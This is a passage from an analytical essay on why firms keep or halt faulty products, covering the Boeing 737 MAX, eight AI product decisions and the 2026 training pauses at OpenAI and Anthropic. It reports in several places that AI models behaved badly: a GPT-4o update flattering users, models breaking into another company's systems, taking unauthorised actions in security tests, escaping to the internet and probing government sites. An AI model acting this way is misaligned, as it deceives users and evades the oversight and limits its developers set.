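Airlines would save money if pilots who already flew the 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator training. Boeing made this a design objective and a selling point. In December 2011, it promised to pay Southwest Airlines $1m for each MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the old and new models interchangeably. In July 2014, Boeing announced that pilots would not need simulator training, two years before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave provisional approval. The FAA eventually accepted computer-based training that took about two hours.

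The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12–15m on each MAX, so the payment to Southwest would have been only about 7–8% of the profit on a plane. Boeing probably had more to lose if expensive training for the MAX led airlines to choose Airbus. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 warned colleagues in 2015 that some customers would not have access to enough simulators.

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing left out a backup system for measuring airspeed partly because it might have led to a requirement for simulator training. Boeing also did not tell pilots that MCAS existed. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Investigators found no evidence that Boeing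 gave this result to the FAA or to airlines, and Boeing said the rules did not require it to.

Competition with Airbus only partly explains these decisions. Boeing could have met its schedule and still connected MCAS to both sensors, as it later planned to do. The investigators also blamed mistaken assumptions about pilots, a habit of withholding information, and weak supervision by the FAA, which let Boeing employees do much of its checking.

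#### Between the crashes

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing and the FAA warned pilots within days but did not mention MCAS by name. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after they had asked about it.

In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and said it lacked the data to justify grounding them. On 10 March 2019, MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

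The decision to keep flying may have looked less reckless at the time than the estimate now suggests. If the fleet had a life of 30 years, for example, 15 crashes would average one every two years, or about a 20% chance of a crash in five months. The real chance was probably lower in the early months, because most of the planes on order had not yet been built. But even a 5% chance would have been very high for an airliner. According to press reports, Southwest later lost about $67,000 a day on each grounded plane. At that rate, grounding its 34 planes for the 132 days between the crashes would have cost about $300m.

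Rivalry explains the planes' design better than it explains the decision to keep them flying after the first crash. The FAA also let them fly, and it had no sales to lose to Airbus, although the investigators accused it of being too close to Boeing. Its head of aviation safety told the committee's leaders in February 2019 that the crash was a "one off" caused by poor pilot performance. Blaming the pilots made it easier to keep the planes flying, as blaming users had done with Horizon.

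Boeing stuck to its training objective after the first crash. In January 2019, it asked the FAA to require only that pilots read printed material about MCAS. On 1 March, the FAA warned Boeing that its changes to the software might require more than that, and the second crash came nine days later. Boeing finally recommended simulator training in January 2020, by which time the crashes had cost it nearly $19bn. It had saved roughly $7bn in development costs by updating the 737 instead of designing a new plane.

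Boeing was more like the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's game than the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It had fallen behind and taken a faster route, and the setback hit Boeing while Airbus went on selling planes, so Airbus had little reason to slow down with it. AI developers would have much more reason to restrain one another if an accident at one of them led governments to restrict them all than if customers moved to a competitor.

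## AI products that were withdrawn, delayed or kept

Boeing kept the 737 MAX flying after one crash, and regulators grounded it after a second. Companies with faulty AI products have also had to decide whether to keep them in use, usually with fewer lives at risk. Enough is public about eight of these decisions to compare them. Six, made from 2021 to 2025, concern Zillow's home-buying business, Cruise's robotaxis, Microsoft's Recall, Google's AI Overviews, Apple's news summaries and an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The other two, from 2026, concern Waymo's robotaxis and an image tool from Meta.

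If the pressures described so far are strong, firms are likely to be slow to stop a deployment when they have spent a lot, have no alternative to return to, or can leave other people to bear the harm.

### Reversals within days

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company watched the reaction over the weekend and decided by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

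Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not identify flattery as the problem. The automated tests looked good but did not measure flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision. Like the usage quotas at the medical-device company, its figures measured something other than reliability, because people can enjoy flattery that is bad for them.

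The rollback was easy because OpenAI still had the earlier version and ChatGPT kept working for its 500 million weekly users throughout. Withdrawing the whole model was harder. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users attached to the older model protested, and the company brought it back for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Meta reversed itself just as quickly in July 2026. Its new image generator, Muse Image, could use photos from any public Instagram account as a reference for new pictures unless the owner opted out. *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (Veiga, 2026) reports that users spread instructions for opting out and that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to change their settings. Meta removed the feature on Friday 10 July but kept the rest of Muse Image. PYMNTS's *Meta Shuts Down AI Image Tool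 Following Backlash* (2026) puts the removal three days after launch.

Meta's feature worked as designed, so the case shows how a company responds to public anger more than how it responds to an unreliable system. Stan (2026) reports in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* that a Google Earth AI feature lasted only a day that summer. Products this new have few users who rely on them, and nobody has yet dismissed the staff who did the work before.

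### Faults that outsiders reported

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a selling point for a new line of laptops. Recall regularly saves images of the screen so users can search for things they have seen. Security researchers warned that an intruder could read the saved images. Microsoft responded by turning Recall off by default and adding encryption, but still planned to release it with the laptops on 18 June.

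Five days before that date, Microsoft decided to offer Recall only to volunteers who test Windows, beginning "in the coming weeks", according to Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). Microsoft then delayed the volunteers' version to October, GeekWire reported, and other users did not get Recall until April 2025. The laptops went on sale on time without it. The delay would have cost Microsoft and the laptop makers far more if the laptops had needed Recall to work.

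Apple took longer to act, although its feature was easy to do without. iPhones could use AI to summarize notifications, and in December 2024 one displayed the false claim, with the BBC's logo, that the murder suspect Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Willison (2024) noted a similar mistake, in which the feature summarized a New York Times story about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister as "Netanyahu arrested".

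The BBC complained that month, but Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to make clear that AI had written the summaries. News organisations and press groups thought this was not enough. About five weeks after the complaint, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps, as the BBC reported in *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

Apple had a good fallback, because phones without summaries would have shown the original notifications. The false headlines mainly hurt news organisations and their readers, which may have made the problem less urgent for Apple. But the five-week wait included the Christmas holidays, and Apple made the change through a software update released first to testers. A slow complaints process could explain the wait equally well.

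Apple's suspension was temporary. The summaries returned in a test version of the iPhone's software in July 2025, printed in italics and labelled as AI-written, and users could choose whether to have them for news apps, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). They are also in the finished version, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*. Apple said it had improved the summaries, but labelling them as AI-written does not in itself make them more accurate.

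#### Google keeps AI Overviews

In May 2024, Google began showing AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary search results for everyone in the United States. Within about two weeks, users were sharing answers that recommended eating rocks or using glue to keep cheese on pizza, but Google kept the feature running.

Google explained in *AI Overviews* that the advice on rocks came from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Google had made more than a dozen changes, such as relying less on satire and forum posts. It also stopped showing overviews for some kinds of query, which amounts to a partial pause.

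Google defended keeping the overviews by saying that they were as accurate as an older feature that quotes websites, that users were more satisfied with their searches, and that many of the worst screenshots were fake. It had found content policy violations in fewer than one in 7 million of the unique queries that produced an overview. But that figure covers violations such as harmful or obscene answers, and many wrong answers don't violate the policies, so it provides little evidence of how often the overviews were mistaken.

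Some of the genuine errors were dangerous, according to Newsday, and most of the harm from bad advice falls on the person who follows it. Google also stood to make money from the overviews. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* pointed out that the company was preparing to put advertisements in them, and argued that it would pause only when that suited it. This is a journalist's reading of Google's motives. If Google's own figures were right, correcting the errors without switching the feature off may also have been best for users. The overviews kept spreading, and by July 2025 Google was reporting 2 billion monthly users.

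### Zillow and Cruise

Zillow, an American property website, bought houses through Zillow Offers, renovated them and resold them. To make a profit, it had to predict, partly with software, what each house would sell for some months later. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Because it had overpaid, Zillow (2021) then reduced the stated value of its houses by about $304m, or about $31,000 for each home it bought that quarter.

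News broke on 17 October that Zillow had paused its house purchases for the rest of the year. The company blamed a labour shortage, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). On 2 November, it closed its house-buying business and announced that it would cut about a quarter of its staff. The chief executive now said that the difficulty of forecasting house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". The labour shortage did play a part, since Zillow also blamed low revenue on a shortage of renovation and resale capacity in its results. But the forecasting problem was a more important cause of the pause, and the company did not mention it at first.

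Zillow seems to have stopped soon after its losses became large. Its home-buying and selling business lost $118m before tax in the first half of 2021 and $422m in the third quarter. Zillow still had $3.2bn in cash and investments, so it had not run out of money.

Zillow's home-buying business was easier to close than its size suggests. The company could recover much of what it had spent by reselling the houses, and was offering about 7,000 of them to investors for $2.8bn. It bore the losses from its own pricing errors, since sellers gained when it overpaid. Continuing would also have required a lot of new money. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes the company as saying that making the business large enough to be reliably profitable would take "too much equity capital".

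Zillow had already committed to buying more homes when it decided to close its home-buying business. It held about 9,800 homes and had 8,200 under contract, according to RISMedia (2021), and it expected to lose another $240–265m in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. Zillow had to complete those purchases whether or not it kept the business open, so they were no reason to continue. It finished winding down the business in 2022 and began referring sellers to a competitor, Opendoor.

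#### Cruise

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' (DMV) *Order of Suspension* (2023), Cruise met the agency the next day and showed a video that ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October, it suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that Cruise's staff had meant to show regulators the full video but had trouble with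 internet connections, and that they did not bring up the dragging themselves.

Cruise kept operating for 22 days after the crash and halted its driverless cars in other states only after the California DMV had suspended its permits. San Francisco had already asked another state regulator to set safety requirements before letting robotaxi companies expand, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

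The suspension had no set end date, and GM kept funding Cruise for nearly 14 months. It stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10bn on Cruise since 2016. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, and expected to save more than $1bn a year. It moved Cruise's work into driver-assistance systems for its own cars, so it did not lose everything it had paid for.

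GM may have kept Cruise going for those 14 months because it had already spent so much. It may also have had good reason to wait, because California could restore the permits and a disbanded engineering team would be hard to rebuild. The dates fit both explanations. Competition worked differently here than in the race models. GM cited its rivals' progress as a reason to stop, and a company that is far behind and sees little chance of catching up can save money by leaving.

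### Waymo's two pauses

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars drove into closed construction zones on Phoenix freeways. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing these events on 20 April, according to Neowin (2026), which cited the company's filing with the federal road safety regulator.

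Waymo kept its cars on the freeways during the review. The American Bazaar (2026) reports six incidents in Phoenix in April and seven more in San Francisco in May. SFist (2026) reports that by 22 May, about a month after the review began, Waymo had suspended freeway service in four areas. A day earlier, it had halted all service in four other cities because of extreme weather, after some of its cars drove into floodwater.

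In June, Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles because it sometimes missed signs that a road was closed or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards (Quartz, 2026). An American vehicle recall requires the maker to fix a defect but, unlike a recall under the EU's AI Act, need not take anything out of use. Waymo's cars kept driving on other roads.

Freeway rides returned gradually from late July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. The DMV barred the company from California's freeways on 11 November, calling its freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere, though the order applied only in California. It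 said the construction-zone incident caused no collisions or injuries. By late November it had recalled 4,488 vehicles and still had no final fix, according to Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*.

Waymo could pause its freeway rides because its cars had other roads to use, and it still provides more than half a million rides a week. The pause in May failed because the company returned to the freeways before it had fixed the fault.

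The opening example left out this danger. There, the insurer's investigation always revealed the true error rate. Suppose instead that when errors are expensive, the investigation wrongly finds them cheap 30% of the time. The insurer would then resume and lose $6m in each of the two remaining quarters. The pause is now worth

−1 + ½ × 4 + ½ × 0.3 × (−12) = −$0.8m.

That is still far better than continuing without an investigation, which loses $6m, but worse than stopping for good. Pausing is better than stopping for good only if the investigation misses expensive errors less than about 17% of the time.

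Waymo has a serious argument for staying on the road. It says its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers over 270 million miles. If passengers go back to human drivers during a pause, more of them may get hurt. But closed freeway lanes make up a tiny part of that mileage, so the average is weak evidence of how safely the cars handle them. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo's software changes constantly, so older data may not reflect how the current system performs. The halt is a setback for Waymo, which is pushing to expand rapidly. That push may have hurried the return in July, though no public evidence shows that it did.

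### Comparing the eight decisions

| Product | What went wrong | Who raised it first | Time to act | Known spending | Going back | Who decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zillow Offers, closed 2021 | Overpaid for houses | Unknown | 16 days from pause to closure | Billions, mostly in houses | Slow: houses to sell, staff to cut | Company |
| Cruise, suspended 2023, ended 2024 | Car dragged a pedestrian | Another agency told the regulator | 22 days to suspension, 14 more months to the end | Over $10bn | Hard: no other service | Regulator, then GM |
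| Microsoft Recall, delayed 2024 | Saved images at risk | Security researchers | 24 days from announcement | Unknown | Easy: not yet released | Company |
| Google AI Overviews, kept 2024 | False answers | Users | About a week to corrections | Unknown | Easy: normal search remained | Company |
| Apple news summaries, paused 2025 | False headlines | BBC | About five weeks | Unknown | Easy: original alerts remained | Company, under pressure from the press |
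| GPT-4o update, rolled back 2025 | Flattery | OpenAI's testers | Three days from full release | Unknown | Easy: old version remained | Company |
| Meta image feature, withdrawn 2026 | Used photos without asking | Instagram users | Three days | Unknown | Easy: rest of tool remained | Company |
| Waymo on freeways, paused twice in 2026 | Entered closed roads | Waymo's safety committee | About a month, first pause | Unknown | Fairly easy: other roads | Company, then regulator |

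The times are only roughly comparable because they start from different events. Apple's starts with a complaint, while Zillow's starts when the company had already paused its purchases.

Zillow and GM both closed businesses that had cost them billions, so sunk costs did not make it impossible to stop. They could still have delayed the closures. Guenzel's merger study found that an unexpected rise in cost delayed a sale by weeks or months, and the delays at Zillow and GM could have been as long. To find out, we would need to know when the two firms would have stopped if they had spent less.

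Both companies also had to decide whether to put in a lot more money. GM could save over $1bn a year by leaving, and Zillow would have needed new capital to grow. A firm that has already paid for a claims system and can run it cheaply may never have to approve that kind of spending, so it may never have to review whether the system is worth the money. Zillow and Cruise are therefore poor guides to how long such a firm would keep using its system.

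In the other six cases, the company could remove one part and leave its main business intact. Meta dropped a feature and kept the image generator, Microsoft sold its laptops without Recall, and Waymo's cars took other streets. This probably explains much of how quickly the companies acted. But being able to remove a part did not always lead a company to do so quickly. Apple waited five weeks, and Google chose not to switch off its overviews, though it could have. Google had more at stake than Apple, since search is its main business and news summaries were a minor phone feature.

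The evidence is mixed on whether firms are more willing to pause or withdraw AI products when they bear the harm themselves. Zillow closed its home-buying business after losing money on its own mistakes, which fits this theory, but OpenAI and Meta acted within days when the harm fell mainly on other people. Public criticism may have given them a reason to act by threatening their reputations. If so, we should expect companies to act more slowly when the people harmed cannot easily make themselves heard.

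Employees raised concerns first in the GPT-4o and Waymo cases, but neither company stopped at first. OpenAI released the update, and Waymo kept driving on freeways for another month. Leaders at both companies had been warned, but the evidence behind the warnings was thin compared with figures that looked good. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, and other companies may have acted on such warnings before outsiders heard of the problem.

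These influences also tend to occur together, so eight cases can't separate them. The two businesses that had spent the most were also among the hardest to unwind, and one of them faced a regulator. The cases also provide almost no evidence about firms that buy AI from others. None of the eight companies was tied to an outside AI supplier by a take-or-pay contract, as far as the public record shows, and none had dismissed the people who could take over from the AI. Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank come closer, but both kept their AI running.

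### Decisions that stay out of the news

The motives in these cases are mostly guesswork. Companies explain their decisions in statements written for customers, investors and regulators, and Zillow left its most important reason out of its first explanation. Emails and minutes, like those that investigators obtained from Boeing, would be much better evidence, but they usually become public only after a disaster or a lawsuit.

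A bigger problem is that these cases are not typical. Seven of the eight ended in some kind of halt, but halts, like firms' returns to human staff, attract more news coverage than decisions to carry on. The faults were also unusually easy to see. Anyone could photograph a false headline or film a robotaxi passing the police. A claimant whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay sees only their own refusal and may not know that AI was involved.

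Suppose that 1,000 deployed systems have serious faults and that outsiders can see the faults in 100 of them. Firms stop 70% of those 100 because of criticism, and 10% of the other 900. Someone relying on news reports would think that firms stop 70% of faulty systems, when the true figure is 16% (70 + 90 out of 1,000). The fault in the Cruise case nearly stayed hidden. If no other agency had told the DMV about the dragging, the crash might have looked like an accident in which the robotaxi braked as hard as it could.

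Some stops also go unreported, such as when a company cancels a bad product before announcing it. Leaving them out makes firms look less willing to stop than they are.

Surveys could in principle count both kinds of decision. ANI's *AI Rollback* (2026) reports a survey in which 18% of organisations had rolled back or abandoned AI projects, citing poor quality and problems with adoption. CambrianEdge.ai, which sells workplace AI tools, published the survey after questioning 775 professionals at 104 organisations, including law firms, marketing agencies, start-ups and schools. The 18% is therefore about 19 organisations. Even if CambrianEdge.ai had chosen the 104 at random, the true share could be from about 11% to 26%. The company also had an interest in its main conclusion, that projects fail because firms have not organised their staff to work with AI.

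The survey would not settle the question even with a larger sample. Its 18% combines organisations that abandoned a small trial with those that switched off a system they depended on. It also doesn't show how many of the other 82% had found a serious fault and carried on. To measure whether firms persist with a system despite a serious fault, researchers would survey firms that had found one and ask what each did next and how long that took.

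## The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 despite financial pressure to continue, so such pressure does not make pausing impossible. Anthropic owed hundreds of billions of dollars for computing, OpenAI had spent far more than it earned in 2025, and both were reportedly preparing to list their shares. OpenAI halted part of its training twice in 2026. Anthropic had dropped a written promise to pause in its policy that February, but it halted some training in the summer and postponed its next large training run in November.

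### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay new models whenever their abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. It planned to test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it grew fourfold, and to design the tests to give warning early enough for it to stop in time. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called the promise to pause or delay perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

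In 2023, Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause" and to keep supplying its partners with existing models during one. It added that other companies having dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one. It could imagine loosening the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe.

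Anthropic's commitment to pause training lasted until version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Under that version, from May 2025, Anthropic would pause training if a new model became as capable as an existing model that needed stronger security than the company had in place.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the previous version on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. It still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when it has strong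 evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

The pressure to race is probably greatest when a careless rival is a few months behind, and neither situation includes such a rival. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would seldom have to delay because of its lead.

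The company also now allows itself to justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to a risk that other developers already create. If that argument plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the decision. The new governance commitments do not include the promise about finances.

The February change removed an obligation to pause. In version 3.1 of the policy, published in April, Anthropic made explicit that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy does not require it.

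#### Reasons and criticism

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. A single company might also be unable to build some future safeguards. For example, the research institute RAND considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

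In the new policy, Anthropic also argues that if one developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

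Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI developer's safety commitments were worth anything. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure, an explanation Mowshowitz considered oversimplified but not wrong.

Anthropic's argument about careless rivals is stronger for long pauses than for short ones. A developer three months ahead can stop for six weeks and still be ahead. A company needs a binding rule mainly when it would rather not stop, and the new promise, unlike the 2023 one, leaves out that case. But the 2023 promise was voluntary and the board could always amend it, so it never bound the company very tightly. Anthropic at least changed it openly, before reaching the levels at which it expected to be unable to comply.

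### Two halts in the summer

OpenAI began slowing down over its Astra model. On 7 August, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. OpenAI announced a wider slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It cited the evidence about Astra and a July incident in which its models had broken into another company's systems during an internal test.

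OpenAI had halted some of its reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The halt lasted two weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The company also moved resources into safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It added monitoring tools that alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and stop the work automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Astra was on sale by 11 September, no more than five weeks after the first report of the slowdown.

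Around the beginning of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Its models had also taken unauthorised actions during security tests, in incidents reported in late July. The pause was partial. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, Anthropic froze some reinforcement learning environments and stopped non-essential training. It also built a tool that blocks attempts to escape a test. Since April, before the incidents, it had been moving about 150 product engineers into security work.

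The incidents prompted an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it within hours. Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited the letter with the training halts. That is hard to check because both companies had just had incidents that gave them reason enough to stop.

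Endorsing the letter carried little competitive risk for the companies, since such a mechanism would require them to slow down only if their rivals did too. A company that would like to pause but fears losing customers has good reason to support one.

### OpenAI stops again

OpenAI's second halt began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and ended on 1 October. The company gave these dates in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Nine days before the halt, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that chief executive Sam Altman was discussing a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, but OpenAI stopped without waiting for them.

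This time OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. 北京商报 reports that ChatGPT and the service for outside developers were unaffected. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites during the summer. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again.

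The second halt suggests that the first had not solved the problem. Waymo's cars likewise entered closed freeway lanes again after the company's first pause. But the monitoring may have improved. According to 北京商报, OpenAI's system raised an alarm within 15 minutes of the September incident, which OpenAI considered less serious than the earlier ones.

OpenAI also decided to begin a new training run with more safeguards instead of restarting the affected one. It therefore abandoned some work it had already paid for, which a company swayed by sunk costs should find difficult. How strongly this suggests that OpenAI can resist sunk costs depends on how far the run had got, because a few days of computing is much easier to write off than several months.

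On 28 September, during the halt, OpenAI also held back a finished product. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company announced the delay at an awkward time, the day before its annual conference for software developers.

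Regulators had ordered the suspension of Cruise's robotaxis, but none had ordered these pauses. President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But lawmakers were pressing the companies to slow down, and AI executives were due to meet the president the day after OpenAI announced its delay. OpenAI may have hoped to show that it could restrain itself.

### Anthropic's November delay

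In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, joint work by democratic governments and industry to control the pace of AI, and cooperation with China on safety. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law and announced steps Anthropic was taking on its own.

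Anthropic moved its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its current models stayed on sale. More than 100 technical employees were moving from the teams that build models to work on safety (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

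Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay, which was meant to hold the company to a higher standard. He also argued that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Delaying one training run is consistent with this position, since Amodei objects to stopping the whole field, not to slowing it down.

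Anthropic was facing heavy criticism at the time. On 18 November, the day before its shares began trading, signers of a statement organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that it was "not a safe AI company". They accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported, and the organisers also cited the February policy change. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that over 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day of the listing.

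The essay did not satisfy all of these critics. Amodei believes that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate". He grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company.

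| Halt | What stopped | What continued | Trigger | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Some reinforcement learning | Other training, existing products | Break-in by its models, signs of hacking ability in Astra | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, announced about 1 September | Some training of unreleased models | Existing products | Unauthorised actions in security tests | Several weeks |
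| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | ChatGPT, service for developers | A research model reached the internet | 11 days |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Next pretraining run, general release of new advanced models | Existing products | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks for pretraining |

### What the halts cost

Neither company said how much its halts cost, but Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate. It spent $9.7bn on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026, or about $370m a week. If all of that capacity had stood idle for six weeks, Anthropic would have wasted about $2.2bn, less than 3% of what it had just raised by selling shares. Its spending has probably grown since then, but pretraining is only part of its research and the chips can do other work during a halt, so the real cost may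 well be lower.

Taking its products off sale would have cost far more. Six weeks of revenue at the third-quarter rate is about $7.8bn, and some customers would have switched to a competitor permanently.

OpenAI may have recovered some of the cost of its September halt by using the idle chips to serve customers. Siddiqui reports that demand for Astra had forced the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan.

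Anthropic's larger loss may be time. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are so closely matched. If a rival is three months behind, Anthropic could lose about half its lead unless it makes up the time later. Each week of delay also means more lost progress than it used to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The staff transfers could keep slowing the company after the delay ends, because Amodei said those who had already moved would stay in safety work indefinitely.

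Investors did not seem alarmed. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, adding roughly $260bn to the company's value. The delay may not have caused the rise. Nolan mentions rumours that weekend, which Anthropic had not confirmed, that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The shares might also have risen further without the delay. But they probably would not have risen so much if investors had taken the delay as a sign of much slower growth.

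### How hard a test the halts were

A developer can stop despite large commitments and a planned share sale. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted training while they were reportedly preparing to list, when pressure from investors should have been strongest. OpenAI halted training twice and also held back a finished model. Anthropic announced its longest delay 11 days after listing, when it risked disappointing new shareholders. It also acted alone, although nine months earlier it had argued that a company that stops alone could make the world less safe.

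But these halts cost the companies less than withdrawing a model already on sale would have. In all four cases, existing models kept earning the money that pays for the computing contracts. The two release decisions applied only to new models, so no customer lost a system they were using. The halts are therefore weak evidence of what either company would do if its best-selling model turned out to be unreliable.

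Three of the four halts also came after public incidents that the companies had to answer for. Carrying on might have lost them trust, brought new regulation or led to another break-in. In the terms of the insurance example, they were bearing more of the harm from their own errors. Nolan observes that the two companies seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, without slowing so much that customers left. If so, the summer halts were partly good business, and they do not show that either company would make a large sacrifice for safety.

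The November delay is harder to explain this way because no incident preceded it. Criticism and protests may have influenced the company, as may the prospect of extra safety rules, which it had warned investors its own policy might soon trigger. Even so, it stopped before an accident forced it to, which is the best evidence in these cases that a developer can act on a risk before it causes harm.

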